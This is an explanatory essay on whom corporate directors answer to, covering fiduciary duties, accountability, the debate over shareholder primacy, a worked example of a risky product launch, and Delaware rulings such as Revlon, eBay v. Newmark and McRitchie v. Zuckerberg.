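# Who a corporate director answers to: shareholders, stakeholders or the public interest

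## What it means for a board to answer to someone

Company directors control large amounts of money and property that are not their own, and lawyers have disagreed since at least the 1930s about whose interests directors should serve. One answer is the shareholders' interests. Another is the interests of all stakeholders, meaning everyone the company materially affects, such as employees, creditors, customers, neighbours and the public. Some companies also commit themselves to a public mission, such as curing a disease. Much of the time these answers lead to the same decision, since a company that cheats its customers seldom makes money for long. They conflict when a profitable decision could seriously harm people outside the company.

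A corporation is a legal person that its founders create by filing a document with a government. It can own property, borrow and go to court in its own name, and it continues after its founders leave or die. More than half of the corporations whose shares trade on US stock exchanges, including 67.7% of the Fortune 500, are incorporated in Delaware, according to *Facts and Myths*, a page on the state's company-law website. Delaware law is therefore a sensible guide to the ordinary publicly traded corporation. Under the *Formation* subchapter of the Delaware General Corporation Law, founders may give the corporation's purpose as "any lawful act or activity", and they need not name anyone it is meant to benefit.

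A share is a unit of ownership in the company. It usually carries a vote and a claim on whatever is left after the company has paid its debts. Unless the founders arrange otherwise, shareholders (Americans often say stockholders) are not personally liable for those debts, so someone who pays $100 for shares can lose at most $100. Lawyers call this limited liability.

A company's board of directors is in charge of it. Under the Delaware General Corporation Law's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the company's business or directs those who do. In practice, it appoints officers, such as a chief executive and a chief financial officer, to run the company day to day. Shareholders neither manage the business nor direct those who do, although people may like to think they run it, as a law casebook on H2O, a free online platform, warns students. *The Structure of the Board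 of Directors* (Hopt and Leyens, 2021) describes how board structures differ between countries. American and British companies put executives and outside directors on a single board, while German companies have a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board that monitors it.

### Care and loyalty

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they hold power for other people. They have a legal duty to use that power carefully, called the duty of care, and for those people's benefit rather than their own, called the duty of loyalty.

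The duty of care is about how directors make decisions. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to this part of its law, directors must inform themselves of the facts that are material to a decision and read critically what managers give them, though they need not read everything. A judge will look at how long they had, what they read and whether they took expert advice. Delaware courts typically intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. Delaware also lets a company's founding certificate exempt directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law.

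The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests directors serve when they make decisions. A director breaches it by selling his own land to the company at an inflated price, or by using confidential company information to make money for himself. Loyalty also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to keep the company within the law, and forbids them to break the law for profit.

Courts leave directors alone in a very wide range of decisions that fall between these two duties. The business judgment rule is the presumption that protects informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no personal stake in them. A judge who applies it does not ask whether the decision was good or turned out well. When most of the board has a personal stake, the presumption may no longer apply. The directors must then generally show that the deal was fair, unless informed, disinterested directors or shareholders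 approved it.

When directors breach a duty, the victim is usually the company, and the directors themselves decide whether it sues. Because they are unlikely to sue themselves, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and the company receives any money recovered. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. According to *The Demand Review Committee*, an article in Business Law Today, plaintiffs usually allege futility, and the directors respond by asking the court to dismiss the suit because the shareholder did not ask the board first. Such suits are somewhat particular to the United States. Every country has similar duties, but most severely limit shareholder suits to enforce them, according to H2O's *Shareholder Litigation*.

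### Four tests of accountability

People often use "accountable" as a compliment, to mean open or responsible. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, distinguishes this use from accountability as an arrangement that either exists or does not. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the standard definition of the arrangement. One party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

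Bovens was writing about European Union officials, but his definition fits companies well, and it excludes much of what they describe as accountability. A company's report on its good works does not qualify, because no particular body examines it and can act on what it finds. Asking the neighbours what they think before building a factory is consultation, whereas accountability, in Bovens's account, comes after the fact. Consequences must be possible, though they can be informal and the forum need not impose them itself. The forum also need not be the party on whose behalf the actor works, so a court can hold a director to account without being his employer or his beneficiary.

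The definition is easier to apply to a particular board if we ask whose interests the directors must serve, who appoints and removes them, who can sue them, and to whom they must report on their actions. Directors are judged on whether they serve those interests, with their reports as evidence, and they face consequences because others can remove or sue them.

Take an ordinary listed company in Delaware. Its directors must serve the corporation and its stockholders.

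Under the Delaware General Corporation Law's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, a corporation's shareholders elect its directors each year, normally with one vote per share, and holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. These powers have limits. By default the candidates with the most votes win, so when nobody stands against the board's nominees, a single vote is enough to elect each of them. Some companies stagger their elections so that only a third of the seats come up each year. Shareholders then need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the board, and they can normally remove directors only for cause. Directors can usually fill vacancies themselves. A company can also give one class of shares extra votes or its own seats, which is how some founders keep control while owning a minority of the shares.

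The right to sue belongs to a slightly different set of people. A shareholder with a single share can bring a derivative suit, but only if he already held it when the act he complains about took place, according to the note on H2O's *DGCL § 327*. Someone who bought shares yesterday can therefore vote against the directors for last year's decision but cannot sue over it. Employees, customers and neighbours cannot bring a derivative suit. Neither can a fellow director, because the Delaware Supreme Court declined to extend the right to directors when stockholders already had it. Outsiders whom the company injures can sue it for compensation, but that claim does not let them argue that the directors ran the company for the wrong people.

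Of the ways a board answers to others, providing information reaches the most people. US listed companies have had to publish quarterly financial reports since 1970, and anyone may read them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has proposed letting companies report every six months instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026) counted more than 5,000 public comments on the change, which was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) appeared. Shareholders can see more than the public can. Those with a proper purpose may inspect board minutes and the papers directors were given. The statute now limits this right to a fixed list of documents, with narrow exceptions, so shareholders often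 won't be able to see private messages between directors.

Even in the simplest case the answers differ. The public can read the reports, current shareholders can vote, and only those who were shareholders at the time can sue. A group can have a place in one answer and not in the other three. If a group cannot appoint directors, sue them or find out what they did, nobody in the group can enforce a duty owed to it.

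### The company, its shareholders and everyone else

In most countries directors owe their duties to "the company", which is a vague term. Stealing from the company is wrong whatever the company is for. But when a board closes a factory to raise the dividend, the company's interest depends on whether the company is its shareholders, its shareholders and workers together, or an enterprise with interests of its own. Martin Gelter and Geneviève Helleringer (2014) compared American and European law in *Lift not the Painted Veil!* and found that the objective of directors' duties is nowhere clearly defined. American judges speak of duties to the corporation and more often than not add "and its shareholders". French scholars have argued over whether the interest of the company is just the common interest of its shareholders. According to Gelter and Helleringer, the vagueness persists because the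 duties mostly concern what directors must not do.

Directors' obligations also depend on whether they must serve a group or may only consider it. Ignoring employees is a breach if directors have a duty to serve them, but lawful if directors only have permission to consider them. That permission gives directors a defence when shareholders complain, so it reduces what they owe shareholders without giving employees anything they can enforce. British law is in between, requiring directors to have regard to employees and other stakeholders, but only as part of promoting the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders.

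### One duty, different appointers

Directors on the same board can also answer to different people. Gelter and Helleringer found that every major legal system they knew of imposes the same duty of loyalty on all directors, however they got their seats. But many different groups choose directors. German employees choose a third of the supervisory board in companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees and half in larger ones. Venture capitalists often negotiate a seat as a condition of investing in a young company. Lenders sometimes get one when a borrower is in trouble, and the US Treasury appointed directors at some bailed-out financial institutions that had missed payments. Italian law reserves at least one seat for a candidate of minority shareholders when an election is contested.

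Officially, the employees' director and the investor's director must pursue the same goal. Gelter and Helleringer think it is close to hypocritical to require employee representatives and then forbid them to press hard for employees. They argue that directors are likely to stay beholden to whoever appointed them, if only because the appointer can decline to reappoint them. They add that the official goal hardly matters for many decisions, because courts rarely interfere when a board shifts value from one group to another without enriching its own members. They would also let directors appointed by a particular group share sensitive information with that group by default, so that it knows what the board is doing.

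Their argument is stronger on the law than on behaviour. Most of these decisions are protected by the business judgment rule, but they concede that there is limited evidence on how such directors act. The uniform duty also still has some force. In the 2009 Trados case, a Delaware court denied the rule's protection to directors tied to a venture capitalist whose own interests were at stake. Even so, a group that has to choose between being named in the directors' duties and having a seat on the board should probably choose the seat.

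### A profitable product that might do great harm

Suppose a listed company has a new product ready to sell. Its engineers estimate a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $500bn of harm to people outside the company. The company could pay at most $50bn of that, and because of limited liability, the victims could not collect the rest from the shareholders. Delaying the release would let the company remove the risk entirely, but would cost it $2bn. Releasing the product now is lawful, the directors have no personal stake in the choice, and they have read the engineers' estimate.

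The expected loss from a risk is its probability multiplied by its size.

| | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected loss | 1% × $50bn = $0.5bn | $2bn |
| Outsiders' expected loss, after compensation | 1% × $450bn = $4.5bn | $0 |
| Everyone's expected loss | $5bn | $2bn |

A board that counts only its shareholders' loss in the company releases the product, because $0.5bn is less than $2bn, while a board that counts everyone's loss delays, because $5bn is more than $2bn. The two boards agree on all the facts. Compared with delay, release leaves the shareholders $1.5bn better off on average and everyone taken together $3bn worse off.

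The two boards disagree because the company could not pay $450bn of the damage. If it could pay for the whole disaster, its own expected loss would be $5bn, and a board that cared only about shareholders would delay too. Being able to pay a little over $200bn would be enough to change that board's decision. When the company has only $50bn to lose, the shareholders' board delays if the risk is above 4%, while the board that counts everyone's losses delays if it is above 0.4%, so they disagree when the risk is between those figures.

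The example assumes that customers lose nothing by waiting, that no rival sells the same dangerous product in the meantime, and that the shareholders are not among the victims. In reality, an investor with savings spread across the economy might lose more on his other investments because of the disaster than he gained from the early release. Relaxing any of these assumptions could change the answer.

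We can now ask the four questions about this board. If it delays, the $2bn will appear in the company's results, and shareholders who dislike that can vote the directors out. They can also sue, though the business judgment rule makes such a suit hard to win. If it releases the product, 99 times out of 100 nothing happens and nobody complains. The other time, the victims can sue the company until its $50bn is gone. They cannot remove the directors or bring a derivative suit, and they will probably see the engineers' estimate only if their lawsuit gets far enough to force the company to disclose it. The shareholders could do all of these things, but they would be suing over the company's loss of its $50bn.

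## The case for answering to shareholders

The board that counts only its shareholders' losses releases the dangerous product, although everyone taken together would be $3bn better off if it waited. Shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' benefit within the law, therefore needs a good defence. The usual defence is that it benefits society as a whole. *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), by the American law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, argues that companies should serve society and that shareholders' interests deserve no more weight than anyone else's. It holds that the best way to achieve this is to make managers answer only to shareholders.

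Proponents argue that shareholders cannot protect themselves well by contract, so they need control of the company, which gives them a strong incentive to make it valuable. On this view, contracts and regulation protect everyone else, and where that protection is imperfect, making directors answer to other groups as well creates more problems than it solves.

Adolf Berle, a Columbia law professor, argued in 1931 that directors hold their powers in trust for shareholders, and Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied that companies also owe something to society. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, Berle seemed to have accepted Dodd's position by the 1950s. The economist Milton Friedman brought the case for shareholders to a much wider audience in 1970.

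### Contracts and regulation protect everyone else

Most people who deal with a company can bargain over the terms. A lender can negotiate an interest rate and a repayment date, an employee a wage, and a supplier a price. Where bargaining does not protect people well enough, legislators can intervene. Hansmann and Kraakman list safety, pension and discrimination law for workers, product liability and compulsory disclosure for consumers, and environmental law for the public. These rules bind every company, whatever its directors think, and in a democracy voters can remove the legislators who write them.

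The last point mattered a great deal to Friedman (1970), who argued in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* that an executive who spends company money on social causes is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding alone how to spend the tax. Baums and Scott (2005), in *Taking Shareholder Protection Seriously?*, describe a similar worry that a board trading off many groups' interests has only its members' own preferences to guide it.

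But contracts leave a lot out. An employee may move house and learn skills that are useless anywhere else because his managers have told him, though not in writing, that his job is safe. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers pointed out in 1988 that someone who takes over a company can profit by breaking such promises. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, doubt that regulation can fill the gap, since it would be very hard, for instance, to write a rule that companies must treat their workers with dignity. They also have little faith in the political process, noting that the US Supreme Court has given companies a constitutional right to support political campaigns, which lets them spend money to influence the people who regulate them.

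Regulators also tend to know less about a new product than the company that made it. In our example the release is lawful, and only the company has the engineers' estimate.

Hansmann and Kraakman accept that the protection has gaps, but they think it works better than giving employees seats on the board. Employees of the same company often want different things, and they find it even harder to reach decisions with investors.

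The people the disaster would hurt are in a worse position than employees. They have no contract with the company and could not negotiate one, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. They depend on tort law, which lets the victims of wrongs such as negligence claim compensation, and in our example the compensation runs out at $50bn. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that limited liability for torts encourages companies to take too many risks, and that the harm appears to exceed the benefits by far. They would rather make shareholders pay the unmet claims in proportion to their holdings. If the company in our example were worth $50bn, someone with $10,000 of shares could then face a bill for $90,000, so a board that served its shareholders would delay the release.

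In 2001 every major country still limited shareholders' liability for torts. Potential victims are too scattered to lobby for a change, and investors could move their shares or companies to places that kept the limit. Hansmann and Kraakman nevertheless consider the problem relatively small, because nearly everyone else who deals with a company does so by contract. Their argument is reasonable for a chain of clothes shops but much less reassuring for a company whose worst accident could cost ten times its value.

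### Shareholders come last in the queue

Economists call shareholders residual claimants, because they get only what is left once the company has paid everyone else. Suppose a company takes in $100m a year and owes $90m of it to others, leaving $10m for the shareholders. If the directors earn another $1m or waste $1m, the shareholders gain or lose the full amount. Shareholders therefore have a stronger reason than anyone else to care whether the directors decide well.

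Shareholders also have the weakest contract. As Baums and Scott point out, they have no repayment date and no agreed rate of return, so they have little to sue over if they get nothing. Few people would hand over their savings on those terms without some control over whoever was spending them. Other groups benefit too, because the shareholders' money absorbs losses first, which makes everyone else more likely to be paid.

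All this is true as long as the company can pay its bills. If its income fell to $80m, the shareholders would get nothing, and lenders, suppliers and others would be short by $10m. Shareholders with nothing left to lose may favour a gamble, because they would keep any winnings and others would bear any further losses. Shareholders' incentives are good for most business decisions but bad for the one in the running example, an extreme case in which they bear the whole cost of preventing the disaster but only a tenth of the damage.

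### Managers need watching

Another part of the case draws on the economics of agency in Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). In an agency relationship, one person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act on the principal's behalf and make some of the decisions. The agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

Someone who owns all of a company and spends $1,000 of its money on a nicer office loses $1,000. If he sells 5% of the shares, the same office costs him $950. It costs a manager who owns 1% only $10. Jensen and Meckling thought the main problem was probably that a manager with few shares also has less reason to work at finding profitable new ventures, which may cost the company far more than perks like the office.

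Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing his good behaviour, and the loss that remains because some of the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would want. Investors who expect these costs offer less for the shares, so a founder who sells part of his company bears them himself. He may therefore agree to controls such as an outside audit. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

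Agency costs are a reason for managers to answer to somebody, but they do not by themselves show that directors should answer to shareholders. In Jensen and Meckling's model, the outside shares carry no votes. Jensen and Meckling also say that the same problem exists in universities, unions, cooperatives and government departments, none of which has ordinary shareholders. The argument for choosing shareholders has to come from the fact that they are paid last, after everyone else with a claim on the company.

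American experience gives some support to the fear of unwatched managers. Hansmann and Kraakman recall that from the 1930s to the 1960s many American writers trusted professional managers to run large companies in the public interest. That trust faded in the 1970s and 1980s with the failure of the conglomerates, which were groups of unrelated businesses. Hansmann and Kraakman present this account as conventional wisdom more than as a measured result. Gelter, in *Taming or Protecting the Modern Corporation?*, found that arguments for stakeholders in the United States have tended to protect managers from outside investors. In Germany and France, where one large shareholder often controlled a company, reformers used similar arguments to restrain that shareholder. The people who need watching are therefore those who hold power in the company, whether managers or a large shareholder. Hansmann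 and Kraakman also want strong protection for minority shareholders against controlling ones.

### One master or several

In *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991), Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, argued that a manager who must serve both the shareholders and the community answers to neither, because he can respond to complaints from one group by pointing to what he did for the other.

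Jensen made the point more formally in a 2001 paper, *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*. Nobody can maximize two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. Raising a price may increase profits but reduce market share, so a manager told to maximize both has no way to choose. Jensen thought that theories telling managers to serve all stakeholders had the same defect, because they did not say how much weight to give each group. Managers could then do what they liked, and nobody could show that they had failed. Outsiders can judge managers by a single public number, the share price.

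Jensen did not want managers to neglect other groups. Hopt (2024), in *Corporate Purpose and Stakeholder Value*, describes Jensen's position as enlightened value maximization, which means raising the value of the shares while protecting the company's reputation with all its stakeholders. Jensen thought that maximizing value serves society except where there are monopolies or externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. He thought it was the government's job to deal with both.

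Jensen is right that managers need a single goal, but that goal need not be shareholders' wealth. In our example, the board that counts everyone's losses also has a single goal, to minimize the total loss, and it reaches a definite answer, which is to delay. The weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot easily check the figures, so directors could exaggerate the danger to avoid a difficult launch or play it down to get their bonuses.

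The share price has a similar weakness in this case because it can reflect only what investors know, and they have not seen the engineers' estimate. Even if they had, 99 releases out of 100 would end with a higher share price and a decision that seemed right.

### Whether shareholders own the company

Friedman started from the idea that executives are employees of the company's owners. Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, denied in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that shareholders are owners in this sense. They own shares, much as a lender owns a bond, and a share gives its holder certain rights against the company but no right to take its property. Baums and Scott agree in part, calling shareholders owners of the corporation but not of its assets. Jensen and Meckling describe the firm as a legal fiction that links contracts among investors, workers, suppliers and customers, which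 also makes it hard to say what an owner would own.

Stout's point weakens Friedman's argument more than Hansmann and Kraakman's. They argue that shareholder control works best, and that claim does not depend on who owns the company.

Stout also denied that shareholders have a single interest. Some hold their shares for a day and others for decades. Some have all their savings in one company, while others own small stakes in thousands. Some would give up money to avoid hurting people. A board that tries to serve "the shareholders" therefore has to decide which ones to serve.

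The best reply comes from Hansmann, whom Hart and Zingales cite. He argues that shareholders agree with each other more than most groups do because, despite their many differences, they all want the company to make money. Employees, for example, may disagree about pay, hours, job security and which factory to close. The reply is persuasive as long as making money is what shareholders want from the company.

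### Shareholders who care about more than money

The economists Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that many companies should serve their shareholders, but think he and his followers took too narrow a view of what shareholders want. Friedman himself wrote that executives should follow the owners' desires, which will "generally" be to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales point out that ordinary people buy electric cars and fair trade coffee partly for ethical reasons. Someone who would spend $100 of his own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage may well want a company he owns to do the same.

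Friedman could answer that the company should make the money and let shareholders do good with it. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, because shareholders could give away $1m themselves instead of having the company do it. The answer fails when the profit and the harm come from the same act, as in their example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder who hates these killings may do less good by donating his share of the profit to gun control than Walmart would do by not selling the magazines.

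They model this with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, which measures how much a shareholder cares about harm to other people compared with profit. He votes for the harmless option if

λ > (profit from the harmful option − profit from the harmless option) ÷ harm.

Suppose a company can make $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or $100 while causing none. Cleaning up costs $50, so a shareholder votes for it if his λ is above 50/60, or five sixths. In our running example, releasing the product leaves the company $1.5bn better off on average and outsiders $4.5bn worse off. A shareholder therefore votes for delay if his λ is above 1.5/4.5, meaning he cares about strangers' losses more than a third as much as his own company's.

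In the model, people feel responsible only for their own decisions. Someone might buy shares in a gun company at the full price and then vote to stop it selling guns to ordinary citizens. Shareholders' ethics therefore have little effect unless shareholders get to vote, so Hart and Zingales want companies to put broad policy questions to them. To keep out frivolous proposals, they would require support from, say, 5% of the shares. Without such votes, they expect "amoral drift", in which listed companies come to ignore harms that many of their shareholders would prefer to avoid.

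Voting is harder than it was in Friedman's day because most shareholders no longer hold their shares directly. When he wrote, households owned 80% of publicly traded American shares and institutions such as pension and mutual funds owned 16%. By the time of Hart and Zingales's paper, households owned 27% and institutions 60%. Many fund managers think they have a legal duty to vote for whatever makes the most money. Hart and Zingales suggest polling the funds' investors, or setting up index funds that promise to vote a particular way on particular issues. By the time they wrote *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), shareholders were pressing companies much harder on environmental and social questions, sometimes in ways that lowered market value.

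Hart and Zingales acknowledge that directors could present their own interests as ethical concerns, and that shareholder welfare is a vague concept that courts would find hard to enforce. If shareholders' social views differ enough, voting may not combine them into a sensible policy, and market value might then be the best goal available. Competition is another difficulty, because if a rival would sell the same dangerous product anyway, a company that delays its own version may lose the market and prevent little harm. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it in your place.

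A vote in our example would also help by making the board tell shareholders about the 1% risk, which the public would soon hear about. But the potential victims still couldn't vote, so their protection would depend on how much the shareholders cared about them. If the median shareholder's λ were 0.2, the company would release the product.

### Shareholders who own a little of everything

Even entirely selfish shareholders might prefer delay if they owned enough of what the disaster would destroy. Baums and Scott write that diversified outside shareholders, who have no other claim on the firm, are the only people whose sole aim is to maximize its value. This is true when a company's decisions affect only that company. But an investor whose pension is spread over thousands of companies cares about all of them, and would not want one to make $1 by costing the others $2.

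Suppose the shareholders in our example together hold 60% of the assets outside the firm that the disaster would damage. If the company releases the product, their expected loss is 1% × 60% × $450bn = $2.7bn on those assets, plus the company's own $0.5bn. That totals $3.2bn, compared with $2bn for delay, so they prefer delay.

The threshold is again one third because a selfish investor who owns a third of the damaged assets cares as much about the disaster as an unselfish investor who gives strangers' losses a third of the weight of his own.

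Hart and Zingales note a drawback of letting managers serve diversified owners. An investor who owns every airline on a route would rather they didn't undercut each other. Managers who maximized the combined value of that investor's holdings might keep fares high without making an agreement, and competition law would struggle to stop them. Directors have little legal reason to serve such an investor, however, since a Delaware court dismissed a suit in which a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider diversified owners' other investments.

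The 60% figure is also generous. The company's own shareholders would have to own most of what the disaster destroyed, and a disaster destroys homes, public buildings and lives as well as listed companies. A founder with most of his wealth in the company would lose little elsewhere, and would outvote the pension funds if he held most of the votes. If the shareholders owned 20% of the damaged assets, releasing the product would cost them $0.9bn through those assets and $0.5bn through the company, or $1.4bn in total. Waiting would cost them $2bn, so a board that served them would sell the product.

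## What Delaware courts require of directors

For most large American companies, Delaware law determines whether a board may give up that profit to protect strangers. American courts settle disputes between directors and shareholders under the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever it does business. OpenAI's business, Anthropic and most of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware. Shareholders bring these cases in the state's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide them without a jury and give written reasons. The losing side can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

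Delaware's corporate statute puts the board in charge of an ordinary company but does not state whom the board must serve, so judges have had to decide. They require directors to try to increase the company's long-run value for its shareholders, though this rule is less strict in practice than it sounds.

### Henry Ford's dividend

The most famous ruling on the subject comes from Michigan. In 1916 Henry Ford, who controlled the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends although it had plenty of cash. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders who had started a rival car company, sued. According to Open Casebook's *Other Stakeholders*, Ford testified that the company needed the money to benefit its workers and customers, though he probably just didn't want to hand cash to competitors.

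In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business exists mainly to make money for its shareholders. Directors could choose how to pursue profit but could not replace it with another aim. The court made the company pay about $19m in dividends, but it refused to stop Ford from expanding his factories because it thought judges were not business experts. Open Casebook suggests that Ford would almost certainly have kept the dividend money if he had said the company needed it for future investment.

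### Takeovers

The Delaware Supreme Court first dealt with the question directly in the 1980s, when investors were buying up companies against their boards' wishes. Laster (2024) reviewed the main cases in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, an opinion he wrote as a judge of the Court of Chancery.

In *Unocal* (1985), Mesa Petroleum offered $54 a share in cash for enough shares of Unocal, an oil company, to bring its stake to 51%. It planned to pay the remaining shareholders in junk bonds, which are risky debt, so shareholders had a reason to sell quickly even if they thought the price was low. Unocal's board responded by offering debt with a face value of $72 a share to every shareholder except Mesa.

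Directors who resist a takeover may only be protecting their own jobs. In Unocal, the Delaware Supreme Court therefore required directors to show that they saw a threat to the company in good faith and responded reasonably. Only then would they get the usual presumption that they had acted in the company's interest. Unocal's directors passed this test. The court added that directors could consider a bid's effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community. Laster reads this as permission to protect such groups when harm to them would hurt the company. For example, if a raider tried to hire away employees, the board could pay them to stay.

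*Revlon* (1986) showed how limited that permission is. The cosmetics company Revlon had swapped 10 million of its shares for notes, a form of debt, to fend off a bidder, Pantry Pride. The notes later fell in price. When Pantry Pride raised its bid to $56.25 a share and promised to beat any rival, Revlon's board accepted $57.25 from Forstmann Little, a private equity firm. Forstmann also promised to support the price of the notes, and in return got terms that effectively ended the auction.

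The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided to sell the company for cash, their job was to get shareholders the best price. The noteholders' rights were already set by contract. A board may consider other groups, the court wrote, "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". A company that is not being sold may find it easier to borrow later if it treats its lenders well, but shareholders who have sold their shares for cash gain nothing from that.

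### Companies that cannot pay their debts

In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a creditor's argument that directors of a company in or near insolvency owe duties directly to creditors. Directors of a solvent company, even a struggling one, owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company becomes insolvent, creditors can bring a derivative suit, but only for wrongs to the company.

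Laster explains that when a company cannot pay all its creditors, those who will not be paid in full replace the shareholders as last in line for its assets. This gives them a reason to sue if the directors harm the company.

This gives the victims in our example a right they lacked before the disaster. The company would owe them $500bn but could pay only $50bn, so they would be creditors of an insolvent company. They, or more likely a bankruptcy trustee, could then sue the directors on its behalf. But the suit would have to show that the directors had wronged the company, and they probably had not if they made an informed, lawful decision to release in good faith.

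### Craigslist's founders say no to profit

Craigslist, a classified advertising website, charges for only a small share of its ads. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company, and the founder, Craig Newmark, and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, held the rest. According to the Delaware court's judgment, eBay launched a competing site in all fifty states in 2007. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, but eBay replied that it would rather buy theirs.

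The two men spent six months planning their response with lawyers, who wrote at least four formal memoranda on whether it was legal. In January 2008 they took three steps:

- They staggered the board's elections so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself.
- They adopted a "poison pill", which would let the other shareholders buy new shares for almost nothing if eBay increased its stake by even 0.01%.
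- They offered one new share for every five on which a shareholder gave the company the first right to buy. The two men accepted. If eBay did not, its stake would fall to about 24.8%.

In 2010 the Court of Chancery let the staggered board stand but cancelled the other two measures, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the poison pill as a way to protect Craigslist's culture of public service. The court answered that pursuing such aims "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", as quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010). *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* opens with a passage in which the judge, William Chandler, wrote that the "Inc." after a company's name "has to mean at least that".

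The six months of legal advice helped the two men defeat a claim that Newmark had been careless, but it could not save the pill, because the problem was their goal. An article in the law review *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1* compares them with Henry Ford. All three openly said that shareholders' wealth was not their aim, and none seriously tried to connect his decision to it.

The ruling in *eBay v. Newmark* was narrower than people sometimes assume. The court did not make Craigslist charge for more ads. It reviewed the poison pill under the *Unocal* test, which is stricter than the business judgment rule, and the plaintiff, eBay, was a minority shareholder whose rights Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster were cutting back.

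### Meta and the diversified shareholder

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to use shareholder primacy to benefit the public. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them also held small stakes across the rest of the market. McRitchie argued that Meta's directors should therefore consider the company's harm to the whole economy. His complaint cited press reports on internal documents, according to one of which heavier use of Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. It also compared the $5bn the board said Meta had spent on safety with the $44bn it spent buying back its own shares in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, owned only 13.6% of the company but controlled most of the votes.

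In 2024 Laster dismissed the suit. He found no Delaware case explicitly stating that directors serve shareholders only as investors in the company they direct, but he thought the precedents made sense only on that assumption. For example, many of Revlon's noteholders were probably also shareholders, but that did not entitle the board to help them as noteholders. Similarly, when one listed company buys another, judges don't ask whether the seller's shareholders also own shares in the buyer.

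He agreed that harm to outsiders is a serious problem but thought company law was the wrong tool for it, since companies that disliked Delaware's rules could move to another state. Delaware does forbid directors to knowingly break the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain, so legislators can stop a harmful practice by banning it. A company can also write a duty to diversified investors into its certificate of incorporation.

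Laster rejected the idea that directors must ignore outsiders, since a company that everyone hates is unlikely to stay valuable. Directors can consider the economy, society or their shareholders' other investments as long as they do so for the sake of the company's value. In our example, shareholders who owned 60% of the assets at risk would have been better off if their directors had delayed, but the directors could not delay for that reason alone.

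Meta's certificate of incorporation includes the usual clause exempting directors from damages for carelessness. Laster wrote in the opinion that the clause would not have protected directors who had pursued the wrong objective, because that could amount to bad faith. By the same reasoning, directors who set out to serve the public at their shareholders' expense could be personally liable.

### How much freedom directors have

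In ordinary times, courts rarely have to decide whose interests directors must serve. According to Open Casebook, for a very long time lawyers had only one reported case in which shareholder primacy made a difference, *Dodge v. Ford*. The business judgment rule protects nearly any decision if the directors have no conflict of interest and have a plausible business reason, and they can plausibly say that most generous decisions will pay off in the long run.

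*Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a case Laster discusses, shows how much discretion this leaves directors. A company was about to sell one of its businesses for about $700 a share. Just before the sale closed, it used a contractual right to buy back its retired executives' shares at $162.46 each, which left $60m more for the other shareholders. The retired executives sued and lost. Laster thinks the directors could also lawfully have let them keep their shares, if the directors had believed that this would encourage employees to work harder and stay longer.

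The protection weakens in two situations. Directors who are selling the company for cash, as Revlon's were, cannot justify their decisions by long-run benefits that its shareholders will not receive. Directors who deny that they are seeking profit, as Craigslist's did, give up their best defence.

The rule may still influence how directors vote, even if no court would ever review the decision. Open Casebook points out that a conscientious director may ask the company's lawyer whom she has to serve and vote accordingly. This seems a likely way for the doctrine to affect a decision like the one in our example. A lawyer who overstates the duty to maximize profit could therefore make a board more reckless than the law requires.

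### States that let directors consider others

More than thirty states have constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and many states followed while local companies were trying to resist takeovers. Delaware has no such law for ordinary companies. Since 2013, however, it has let founders form public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance other interests against profit.

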